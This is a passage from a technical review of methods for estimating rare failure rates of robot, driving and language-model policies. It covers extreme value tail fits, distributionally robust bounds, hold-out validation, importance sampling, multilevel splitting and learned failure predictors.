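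Moderate exceedances give earlier warning than catastrophes. If 5% of the arm's episodes exceeded 40 N in the test, 500 episodes in use should produce about 25 exceedances. A count of 40 would be three standard deviations above that, which is a good reason to suspend the claim. A count near 25 is less informative, because a change may affect only the far tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two distributions are very close by two standard measures, the gap between their tails can be arbitrarily large at a sufficiently extreme level.

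### Worst-case tails over nearby distributions

If the evaluator expects only a limited change, worst-case analysis can show how much it might matter. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, start from a fitted reference distribution and consider every distribution within a chosen distance δ of it. For each severity level x, they find

the largest P(X > x) among all distributions within δ of the reference.

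The definition of distance has a large effect on the answer. The popular Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities, is far too permissive for tails. However small δ is, the neighbourhood of an exponential-type tail includes distributions so heavy that the worst-case ξ is 1. Around a tail that is already heavy, the worst case declines only logarithmically.

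Blanchet and Murthy therefore use Rényi divergences, a family with an order α. Orders above 1 penalise large density ratios more strongly, and the worst-case shape becomes

ξ* = ξ × α/(α − 1).

When α = 2, the worst case has twice the reference's shape parameter ξ. If the reference has ξ = 0, the worst case does too, but its probabilities are still higher than the reference's.

For α = 2, their equation has a simple solution. If the reference probability is p, the worst-case probability is

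p + √[p(1 − p)(e^δ − 1)].

The next table applies it to the arm's best estimate for forces above 160 N. To make δ easier to interpret, the middle column gives the root-mean-square difference between the two densities, relative to the reference.

| δ | Typical relative difference in density | Worst-case return period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20,500 episodes |
| 0.001 | 3% | 3,700 episodes |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1,300 episodes |
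| 0.05 | 23% | 610 episodes |

A 10% difference would be hard to notice in 2,000 episodes, but it could make the return period fifteen times shorter. At δ = 0.05, the worst-case return period is 610 episodes, which is shorter than the 670 guaranteed by counting. The analysis therefore adds nothing if the only concern is that the model may be wrong for the tested conditions. If the conditions change, the bound from counting no longer applies, and the bound of 610 is informative if the change is no larger than δ.

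Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing α so that ξ* matches the upper end of the confidence interval for ξ, and estimating δ from the mismatch between the data and the fitted model. For 48 years of rainfall data from south-west England, they used α = 2 and δ = 0.05, which raised the estimated 100-year level from 99 mm to 132 mm.

Another test of the method used 2,000 values from a distribution with a jump, in which nothing falls between 5 and 55. About 17% of values lie above the jump, so it is visible in the data. For most block sizes, the 95% intervals from block maxima were still far below the true level exceeded once in 1,000 draws. The worst-case bound was above the true level for every block size, though it was very conservative for small blocks. It also relied on knowing in advance that the distribution had a finite mean.

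Rényi neighbourhoods cannot correct a fitted tail whose ceiling is too low. Every distribution in the neighbourhood stays within that ceiling, because the divergence is infinite if a distribution gives probability to values to which the reference gives none. If the arm's fit ended at 150 N, the worst-case probability of 160 N would be zero for every δ, even with a frozen sensor.

Wasserstein distance avoids this restriction by measuring how much probability has to move and how far. But *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) shows that it has a different drawback for heavy-tailed references. The worst-case probability at a high level x is approximately δ/x^s, where s is a power the analyst chooses when defining the distance, so how quickly the probability declines depends on s and not on the fitted ξ.

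An estimate of δ from the test data reflects only the mismatch visible in those data, not conditions the sample missed or changes that have yet to happen. To cover those, the evaluator has to justify δ from knowledge of how far the conditions could move, and should report the worst-case return period for several values of δ.

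## How tail estimates have fared against known outcomes

An evaluator who can afford 20,000 simulated episodes can test an extrapolation by fitting the tail to 2,000 of them and checking the prediction against the rest:

1. Draw 2,000 episodes at random as the fit set, and set the other 18,000 aside as the hold-out set.
2. Choose a threshold and fit the tail, using only the fit set.
3. Predict how many hold-out episodes exceed each of several high levels.
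4. Compare the predictions with the actual counts.
5. Repeat with new random splits.

For example, the robot arm's fit predicts that about 5.4 of 18,000 episodes will exceed 120 N. If 16 do, the fit has under-predicted the rate by a factor of three.

Evaluators should separately report how often predictions were too low, and by how much, because under-predictions make a policy look safer than it is. Average absolute error on a logarithmic scale doesn't show this, since it is the same for a method that always doubles the true rate as for one that always halves it. The same splits can also test a 95% upper bound on the rate, which should fall below the true rate in about 5% of fits.

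Some studies compare a forecast with the highest hold-out score instead of a count, but the highest score is noisy. Even if the evaluator knew the exact force that the arm exceeds once in 18,000 episodes, the highest of 18,000 forces would be above it 63% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum use several of the top scores in each hold-out set to test forecasts at different rates. In a set of 18,000, the highest score tests the forecast for one episode in 18,000, and the third-highest tests the forecast for one in 6,000.

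Repeated splits reuse the same episodes, so 200 splits of one pool are not 200 independent tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* avoids this by dividing its data into sets that don't overlap, which leaves fewer tests. Episodes that share a layout should all go to the same side of the split. Otherwise the fit set would already contain the hold-out set's hardest layouts.

A hold-out test can reveal a failure that the fit set missed. If the arm's force sensor freezes in one episode in 5,000, a freeze has a 33% chance of appearing in the fit set and a 97% chance of appearing in the hold-out set. A failure that happens once in 200,000 episodes would probably be absent from both. Success at an extrapolation ratio of 9 also doesn't guarantee success at the next step, when the evaluator refits the tail to all 20,000 episodes and extrapolates to one in 200,000.

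### Known CVaR in reinforcement learning

Davar and colleagues tested tail estimates inside a training algorithm, POTPG. At each update, the algorithm estimates CVaR from a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy to lower it. They compared estimates from a peaks-over-threshold fit with estimates from the plain average of the worst costs.

In Davar and colleagues' first experiment, the policy has a single parameter, θ, and each episode's cost is drawn directly from a generalized Pareto distribution with scale (θ − 0.4)² + 2. The best θ is therefore 0.4, and a formula gives the true CVaR. The target was the worst 0.2% of costs, and each update used 2,000 costs, so the plain average relied on only four of them. They ran each method 50 times, with 500 updates per run, for three values of the shape parameter ξ.

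| ξ | True CVaR at the best θ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95 | The tail model found θ faster |
| 0.6 | 344 | The tail model found θ faster, by a wider margin |
| 0.8 | 1,800 | The tail model had the widest lead and a clearly more accurate CVaR |

Both methods still misestimated CVaR after θ had settled. The costs followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly at every threshold, which is the best case for the tail model. The experiment therefore tested sampling error but not the bias from a wrong tail shape.

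The second experiment removed that advantage. In it, a financial institution has sold an option and trades weekly for 26 weeks to offset the risk. The policy has one parameter, which sets how much of a particular component of that risk to offset, and the cost is the shortfall at the end. To find the right answer, Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several parameter values and computed each value's CVaR by averaging its worst 1,000 shortfalls. The lowest CVaR was 40.37, at a parameter of about 0.60.

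Davar and colleagues then trained with far less data. With 1,000 paths per update, the worst 0.1% is a single path, and with 10,000 it is ten. Over 100 runs, the tail model had much smaller errors in both the parameter and the CVaR, and its advantage was greater with 1,000 paths. But neither method converged to the best parameter, which they attribute to bias in both estimates when samples are small. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so the comparison doesn't show how often the tail model understated the risk.

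In October 2026, Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended the method to neural-network policies. They first ran a two-parameter version of the controlled experiment, with ξ = 0.4 and the worst 1% of costs as the target. After 100 updates of 2,000 costs each, the tail model reached (1.99, −0.99), close to the best values of (2, −1). The plain average followed a similar path, but this time it averaged 20 costs per update instead of four.

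Pérez Mendoza and Godin then trained networks to hedge an option whose price occasionally jumped, targeting the worst 0.1% of losses. During the first 15 or so passes through the training data, the tail-model policies improved faster and varied less between runs. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar CVaRs on validation data. They also compared policies on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of cases with the largest option payoffs.

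| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, plain average | Ordinary paths, tail model | Extreme paths, plain average | Extreme paths, tail model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000. This is not evidence of a lower CVaR, because the extreme paths are those with the largest payoffs before hedging, and a policy's own worst losses may occur on other paths. They caution against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk. They compare trained policies and do not report how far the CVaR estimates were from the true values. Their algorithm also restricts ξ to between 0 and 1/2. That may stabilise training, but an evaluator who did the same could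 not detect a ceiling on losses or a very heavy tail.

### EVO on Safety-Gymnasium

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early application of tail models to standard control tasks. Its method, EVAC, learns a distribution of future returns for each state and action, then replaces the unfavourable tail with a generalized Pareto distribution. The excesses used to fit the tail come from the learned distribution, not directly from observed episodes, so errors in that distribution carry over to the fitted tail.

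EVO, by Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fits the tail of episodic cost. It requires

E[C] + q ≤ d,

where q is a safety margin. To calculate the margin, EVO fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed their mean, and takes a quantile of that distribution.

Gao and colleagues trained EVO for ten million steps on eight navigation and locomotion tasks, with six seeds and a cost budget of 25. On the navigation tasks, cost quickly fell below the budget and stayed there. EVO's return was comparable to CPO's. CPO had a higher return on PointGoal1 but exceeded the budget there. The researchers describe EVO as having zero constraint violations, but their learning curves show only average cost.

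The appendices do use a violation rate per episode, but only as part of a combined score:

average return / (share of episodes with a violation + a small constant).

Gao and colleagues then normalise this score across methods. EVO has the highest score on seven of the eight tasks, but readers cannot recover the violation rate from it, because a method with twice the return and twice the violation rate would score about the same. In Chemingui and colleagues' rerun on PointGoal1, which provides clearer evidence about individual episodes, EVO kept about 99% of episodes within budget.

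There are two reasons to doubt that EVO's fitted tail estimates risk accurately. The theorem behind the generalized Pareto distribution concerns high thresholds, but EVO's threshold is the mean cost, which 37% of episodes would exceed if costs were exponential. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when the threshold isn't high enough, and suggest transforming the costs to separate extreme values from ordinary ones. The main experiments also use a sample size of only 20, which gives the shape parameter ξ a standard error of at least 0.2 when ξ is near zero.

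EVO's treatment of old episodes is a more serious problem. To get more data, it reuses costs from earlier policies and corrects for the change in policy with an importance ratio, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Importance sampling normally uses such ratios as weights. EVO multiplies the costs by them:

new cost = ratio × old cost.

Suppose every episode costs 10, and the ratio is 0.5 for half of the episodes and 1.5 for the rest. Weighting the episodes by the ratio leaves every cost at 10, but multiplying the costs by it produces 5 and 15, so half of the episodes appear to exceed the mean by 5. The mean is still correct, but the multiplication created the tail. Gao and colleagues show that adding old episodes makes the fitted parameters less variable, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate.

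The size of the margin also depends on mean cost. According to the appendix, EVO moves further into the tail when mean cost is above the budget and less far when it is below, until the margin reaches zero and the constraint becomes E[C] ≤ d. EVO therefore doesn't hold the violation probability at a fixed level.

Gao and colleagues offer a proof that EVO has a lower violation probability than methods that constrain the mean, but they show only that EVO's upper bound is lower, which does not establish that its probability is lower. They also treat the distribution of excesses above the mean as if it described the whole cost.

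EVO checks its tail model directly by comparing how well a generalized Pareto distribution and a normal distribution fit the training data. The generalized Pareto distribution had a smaller Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative probabilities. That gap is often in the middle of the data rather than the tail, and the test used the same data as the fit. EVO's results are evidence that adding a margin makes training more cautious, but they do not test whether the fitted tail predicts rare costs.

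### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Hold-out tests of real extrapolation are easier to find for language models, where one prompt can play the role of an episode. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from the probability p that a model's response to a given query shows some unwanted behaviour. This probability can be positive even if every response seen so far was a refusal. The severity score is

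s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit. The forecast extends a straight line through the ten highest scores on a logarithmic plot, which is a tail fit with ξ fixed at zero.

The transformation means that −ln p for the riskiest of n queries shrinks in proportion to n^(−σ), where σ is the scale of the exponential tail. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has p = 0.0045%, so that −ln p is 10. If deployment has 100 times as many queries, −ln p falls by a factor of 100^0.5 = 10, to 1. The riskiest of the 100,000 deployment queries then has p = 37%, even though the test would almost never have shown the behaviour.

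To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of four models, they fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the extrapolation ratio ranged from 10 to 900.

| Measure | Straight-line method | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
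| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% in tests that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its tail. Its underestimates tended to be larger than those of the straight-line forecasts.

The average error is surprisingly large given that 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Some of those errors may not matter in practice, such as predicting one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion. But a user cannot tell beforehand which forecasts will miss by more than a factor of ten.

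In the paper, an unbiased method is one that underestimates 50% of the time. But by the argument about noisy maxima, a forecast of the exact one-in-n level would fall below the highest of n scores 63% of the time. The method underestimates 34% of the time, so it tends to predict too high, which is the safer error. The largest tests are also few, because 100,000 queries contain only one non-overlapping pair of sets when the hold-out set has 90,000.

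### Why a forecast comes out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum explain this tendency, and also find a case where the same method does the opposite. They split the forecast error, which is the forecast minus the highest score in deployment, into three main parts:

error ≈ rank term + curvature term + occupancy term.

The rank term is noise from the random positions of the highest scores. The method draws its line by assuming that a share i/(M + 1) of all inputs score above the i-th highest of M scores. On the plot's logarithmic scale, this places the top scores too close to the bulk of the data. With 1,000 scores, the highest is plotted at ln 1,001 = 6.9, but its true position averages 7.5. The tenth-highest is plotted at 4.61, near its true average of 4.66. The line is therefore too steep, and extending it gives forecasts that are too high on average. Other plotting positions can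 remove this bias, but not the noise.

The curvature term makes the forecast too low for tails heavier than exponential and too high for lighter ones. For normal and lognormal tails, this term shrinks relative to the noise as the fit set grows. For power-law and bounded tails, the three-part formula leaves out an error that can be as large as the rank term.

The occupancy term is the under-prediction caused by rare, risky inputs missing from the fit set, like the arm's frozen sensor.

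Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The score was based on the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to the 50 highest scores among 250 prompts and predicted the highest score among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, though the extrapolation ratio was only 8. A forecast can therefore be far off even at a small ratio if the tail changes shape just beyond the data.

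### Training a policy to fail predictably

A better forecasting formula cannot help if common inputs contain no information about how a model behaves on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small fit set and a large simulated deployment set. They draw the forecast line from the fit set, measure its errors on deployment scores beyond the fit set's range, and adjust the model to reduce those errors.

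A model could satisfy this objective by becoming riskier, for instance by raising its scores to meet a line that is too high. To discourage this, the method applies a score's training signal only when doing so would lower that score. Another term in the objective preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum ran one experiment in a gridworld, a grid of squares where an agent must reach a goal and avoid traps. Each layout is one task, scored by the agent's expected regret, which is the return it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. Some kinds of trap are rare, so a small set of layouts used to fit the forecast usually lacks them. Training the agent for predictability reduced the squared forecast error on new layouts by a factor of 14 and also improved the agent's return. Training directly for return reduced the error by a similar amount. With recalibrated forecasts,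 the error fell by a factor of 52 after predictability training and 26 after return training.

The gap was wider in a game in which a language model must never reveal a password. Predictability training reduced the squared error about 60-fold, while training directly against the risk reduced it less than 6-fold. Both methods lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of predictability training reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3 across 40 sets of prompts.

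Making a policy's failures predictable could be useful even if it does not make them rarer, because an evaluator could then trust a smaller test. The method still depends on having the rare cases in the training data. If a certain trap appears in no training layout, it cannot affect the training objective, and the agent may fail there as unpredictably as before.

### Near misses and recorded crashes

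Road traffic provides a harder test because the outcomes come from crash records rather than more samples from the same simulation. Liu and colleagues compared their forecasts for five junctions in Leeds with police crash records from 2021 to 2023. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction using a machine-learning model of driver behaviour trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They made one set of forecasts by fitting each hour separately and averaging the five results, and another by fitting all five hours together.

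| Junction | Recorded crashes per year | 95% interval for the true rate | Average of five forecasts | Forecast from pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

At the remaining junction (a), both forecasts were within about 0.3 of the recorded rate of one crash a year. The averaged forecasts fell inside the interval at all five junctions, and the pooled forecasts did so at three.

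The perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy. The intervals are wide because the five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes between them, and a forecast of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen inside all five. Guessing one crash a year everywhere would have given an average error of 0.53, lower than the 0.61 for the averaged forecasts and the 0.56 for the pooled ones. However, someone would need the crash records to choose such a good constant, and a constant cannot identify the most dangerous junction, which both sets of forecasts did.

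Pooling lowered the forecast for junction b from 1.79 to 0.01, although it should have made the estimates more stable. Every pooled fit has a negative ξ, which puts an upper limit on severity. At junction b, that limit is only 0.03 seconds beyond the point of a crash, so a crash is barely possible under the model. At junction c, the limit is 0.23 seconds short of that point, so the model rules out crashes there, although police recorded two in three years.

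To forecast crashes per year, Liu and colleagues multiply the probability that a conflict above the threshold becomes a crash by the number of observation periods in a year, but they leave out how many such conflicts occur in each period. If there were 50, the forecast should be 50 times higher. The published parameters give forecasts of roughly the reported size only when that factor is missing. The forecasts also apply weekday morning peak traffic to every hour of the year, which makes them too high. Some of the agreement with the crash records may therefore come from offsetting errors.

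The alternatives did much worse. A standard rule-based traffic model produced forecasts that were either zero or invalid because ξ was below −1, as did a second rule-based model. Liu and colleagues used default settings, whereas earlier studies had first calibrated such models to traffic at the junctions. Counting crashes in the machine-learning simulation also failed. It produced no crashes at some junctions, one in five hours at junction c and 27 at junction d, equivalent to 1,752 and 47,304 a year. The simulator's near misses were much more realistic than its crashes, probably because its training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes.

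Betschinske and colleagues call extreme value analysis "very promising" for driving tests. They cite Åsljung and colleagues, who predicted collision rates from ordinary driving. The predictions were consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than counting collisions would, but they depended on how proximity was measured and on other choices in the analysis. Betschinske and colleagues' one significant concern about validity is that the data may not meet the theory's mathematical conditions. They could not assess this in general because it depends on the system and the chosen measure. In their review of ways to shorten road tests, they found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

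A model can also rank risks well and still give the wrong rate. For near misses in Miami, Anis and colleagues report areas under the ROC curve between 0.75 and 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This measure depends only on whether the model ranks riskier situations above safer ones, so multiplying every predicted probability by a constant would leave it unchanged. It therefore cannot validate a return period.

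### Where the tests agree and disagree

The tests differ greatly in how far they extrapolate. The table's ratio for CVaR uses the return period at which the worst fraction of episodes begins.

| Test | Data for each fit | Extrapolation ratio | Tail model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davar and colleagues, exact tail | 2,000 costs | 0.25 | Smaller than the plain average's, direction not reported |
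| Davar and colleagues, hedging | 1,000 or 10,000 paths | 1 or 0.1 | Smaller than the plain average's, direction not reported |
| *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* | 100 to 1,000 queries | 10 to 900 | Too low in 34% of forecasts |
| Schwarzer and Niekum, example with toxic prompts | 250 prompts | 8 | Too low by a factor of about 60 |
| Liu and colleagues, pooled data | 5 hours of traffic | About 700 to 5,000 | Too low at four or more of five junctions |

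Tail models were usually more accurate than simpler estimates from the same data in the tests that compared them. But the simpler estimates were weak baselines, such as an average of one to ten observations, a normal curve fitted to all the scores, or a count of unrealistic simulated crashes. These results show that near misses contain useful information, but not that the estimated rates are accurate enough to certify a policy.

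The results disagree mainly on the direction of the error. The same straight-line method usually gave estimates that were too high for queries about dangerous substances and too low for toxic prompts. Researchers generated all the queries for a given substance from the same instruction, which may have made them fairly uniform. Real users' prompts are more varied, so a few unusual ones are more likely to behave differently from the rest. Evaluation episodes from one fixed layout generator resemble the substance queries, while deployment may resemble the toxic prompts. A successful hold-out test on generated layouts is therefore weaker evidence about deployment than about further episodes from the same generator.

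All five tests in the table compare single best estimates with the outcome, but a safety claim depends on the upper bound. In none of them did anyone predict a trained robot policy's rate of severe violations and then run the policy long enough to count them. For the arm's 160 N level, measuring a rate of one in 20,500 to within 20% would take about two million episodes, or five and a half hours in a simulator that runs 100,000 steps per second. An evaluator could then split that run into hundreds of sets of 2,000 episodes, compute a 95% upper bound from each, and count how often the bound fell below the measured rate. The long run would make the tail model unnecessary for this policy, but the results would help show whether the method can be trusted for similar policies that are too slow or too expensive to run so often.

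## Simulating rare failures directly

An evaluator who controls the simulator can create the conditions that lead to rare failures far more often than they would arise in use, then apply a mathematical correction to estimate the ordinary failure rate. This method works without assuming that the tail continues smoothly beyond the data, but the evaluator must know which conditions lead to failures.

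### Importance sampling

Let s stand for everything random about an episode's conditions, p(s) for their ordinary probability, and f(s) for the probability that the policy fails under them. The failure rate is

P(failure) = the sum over s of p(s) × f(s).

Importance sampling draws the conditions from another distribution, the proposal q(s), which makes failures more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(s) leaves the sum unchanged:

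P(failure) = the sum over s of q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × f(s).

The estimate uses n episodes drawn from q and counts each failure as its weight, w = p(s)/q(s), instead of as 1. It equals the total weight of the failed episodes divided by n, and it is correct on average if q gives some probability to every condition in which the policy can fail.

Suppose a warehouse robot skids on wet floors. The floor is wet in one episode in 1,000, and the robot has a severe collision in one wet episode in ten, so the true rate is one in 10,000. The evaluator runs 2,000 simulated episodes and makes the floor wet in half of them. A wet episode then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a dry one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 100 of the 1,000 wet episodes end in a collision, the estimate is

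100 × 0.002/2,000 = 0.0001.

Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary episodes would need about a million runs for the same precision.

With one known condition, importance sampling is equivalent to testing each condition separately and adding up the results. It also works when conditions vary by degree or when a disturbance, such as sensor noise, acts at every step. In the case of a disturbance at every step, an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps, which can vary enormously. If the ratios are independent and their squares average 1.01, the squared weight over 1,000 steps averages 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, so a few huge weights would dominate the estimate.

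The ideal proposal distribution would generate only failures, in proportion to how likely each is in ordinary use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that constructing it requires knowing the failure probability, which is what the evaluator wants to estimate. Practical methods therefore learn an approximation, usually from examples of failures, which are scarce.

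### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the warehouse robot also has a collision in one dry episode in 10,000, when sunlight blinds its camera. The true rate is now about 0.0002. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 dry episodes contain no such collision, in which case the evaluator would still report 0.0001, half the true rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.00008 to 0.00012. In most of the remaining evaluations, one dry collision adds 0.001 to the estimate and makes it more than five times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a single evaluation will usually give an estimate that is too low and a narrow interval that excludes the true rate.

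*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen without any warning in the data. In its example, a disturbance follows the standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the disturbance is very high or very low. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on the upper failure limit. Suppose the limits are 4 and −3.6. The true failure probability is about 0.00019, but the estimate settles near 0.00003, the probability of exceeding 4. Fewer than one in a trillion draws from the proposal fall below −3.6, so the usual error calculation doesn't reveal the problem.

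*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports the same problem in a simulated control system. A controller balances a pendulum against random torques, and the pendulum falls to the left or right about once in 51,000 episodes. The cross-entropy method, a standard method for learning proposals, learned to push in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 episodes each, its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only about five percentage points, so repeating the evaluation would not have exposed the error.

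Delecki and colleagues' own method uses a neural network to choose the distribution of disturbances based on the system's current state, so it can push further in whichever direction the pendulum is already leaning. Its estimates were 4% too low on average. They also tested it on a car at a crosswalk and two aircraft systems, with failure rates of up to one in 15,000. Across the four systems, its average absolute error was 6% to 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for the same number of ordinary episodes.

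A common safeguard is to draw a share ε of the episodes from the ordinary distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 1/ε. Limiting the weights makes it possible to derive bounds for weighted estimates that hold for a finite number of samples, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops such bounds. But the warehouse proposal missed the blinded camera even though its weights were already below 2. If we assume nothing about dry floors, 1,000 dry episodes with no collision show only that the collision rate on dry floors is below 0.3%. Counting collisions in 2,000 ordinary episodes could have given a bound of 0.15%.

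### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If an episode must pass levels 1, 2 and 3 before reaching level 4, then

P(level 4) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2) × P(level 4, given level 3).

Four stages with a probability of one in ten each give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. For the robot arm, the fitted tail gives a force above 143 N about that probability. Suitable levels are 35, 61, 97 and 143 N, if about a tenth of episodes exceed 35 N. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version with fixed levels, which would work as follows:

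1. Run 1,000 episodes. Whenever the force first passes 35 N, save the complete state of the simulator. Suppose 100 episodes get that far.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, using each about ten times with fresh randomness. Save the state of each run that passes 61 N, again about 100.
3. Start 1,000 runs from those states and save the ones that pass 97 N.
4. Start 1,000 runs from the latest states and count how many pass 143 N.
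5. Multiply the four fractions.

If all runs within a stage were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 19% after 4,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 episodes to reach the same precision, and 4,000 ordinary episodes would have a 67% chance of containing no force above 143 N.

The reduction in runs grows as the event becomes rarer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 with 10% error would take roughly 100,000 runs, compared with 10 million for ordinary sampling.

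Equal stage probabilities minimise the variance for a given number of stages, but the evaluator seldom knows beforehand which levels will produce them. Adaptive versions set the levels during the run. Researchers introduced these versions under the names adaptive multilevel splitting, subset simulation and nested sampling, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015). In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014), Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset study a version that repeatedly discards the runs with the lowest scores and replaces them with new runs that pass the level just set. They prove that the estimate is correct on average if the replacements are independent draws from the right distribution. By their formula, estimating the probability of a one-in-10,000 event with a 10% error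 takes about 9,400 draws, compared with a million ordinary episodes.

That condition fails if the policy always takes its average action and the simulator adds no noise, because all ten runs from a saved state then end identically. The evaluator must then make small random changes to the starting conditions and reject any that bring the score back below the level. Bréhier and colleagues note that this only approximates the right distribution and leaves the runs correlated. Even with a noisy simulator, most of the final runs may descend from a few of the original episodes, so the 19% understates the error. Repeating the whole procedure several times gives a more accurate estimate of the error.

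Splitting also requires a score that rises before the failure. When the arm's force sensor freezes, the force can jump from an ordinary grip to 250 N, with no intermediate level to restart from. The first 1,000 episodes will probably contain no freeze, and an evaluator who concentrates on firm grips will be simulating the wrong episodes.

### Learning from weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) presents a way to learn a proposal even when the final policy almost never fails and the only signal is whether it failed. The experiments used a simulated car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so its own record contained too few falls to learn from, but earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often.

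Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on those earlier episodes to predict the probability of failure. Its inputs were the starting condition (the track's shape or the humanoid's pose), how far training had progressed and, where relevant, how much random exploration the agent was using. The predictions for the final agent don't need to be accurate in absolute terms. If every prediction is ten times too high, the ranking of starting conditions is still right, and the error cancels out of the weighted estimate.

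To find a failure, they drew 1,000 starting conditions for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They estimated the failure rate with importance sampling. The outcome is partly random even for a fixed starting condition s, so the best proposal distribution is proportional to p(s) × √f(s), where p(s) is the ordinary probability of drawing s and f(s) is the probability of failure from s. To approximate this distribution, they drew starting conditions from the ordinary one and kept each with a probability based on its predicted risk.

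| Task | Goal | Ordinary episodes needed | Episodes with the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Driving | Estimate the rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Humanoid | Estimate the rate within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The rate estimates had to be accurate to within a factor of three in 95% of repetitions, and Uesato and colleagues checked them against 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million ordinary humanoid episodes.

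Finding a humanoid failure became thousands of times more efficient, but estimating the failure rate became only 34 times more efficient. A search can stop after any one failure, while a rate estimate has to sample every important kind of failure often enough to weight it correctly.

The method also helped choose between policies. Among 50 humanoid agents saved during training, ordinary sampling found no failures in 36, so it could not rank those 36 against each other. Weighted sampling selected an agent more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary sampling selected. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the final agent would have been a poor default.

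This approach assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to those of its predecessors. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new one, the predictor may steer the evaluation away from the new one. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary sampling alongside the weighted method and relying on the ordinary samples if they include several failures. This at most doubles the computation compared with ordinary sampling alone, but it doesn't help with a new failure too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

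### Recent work on robots and driving systems

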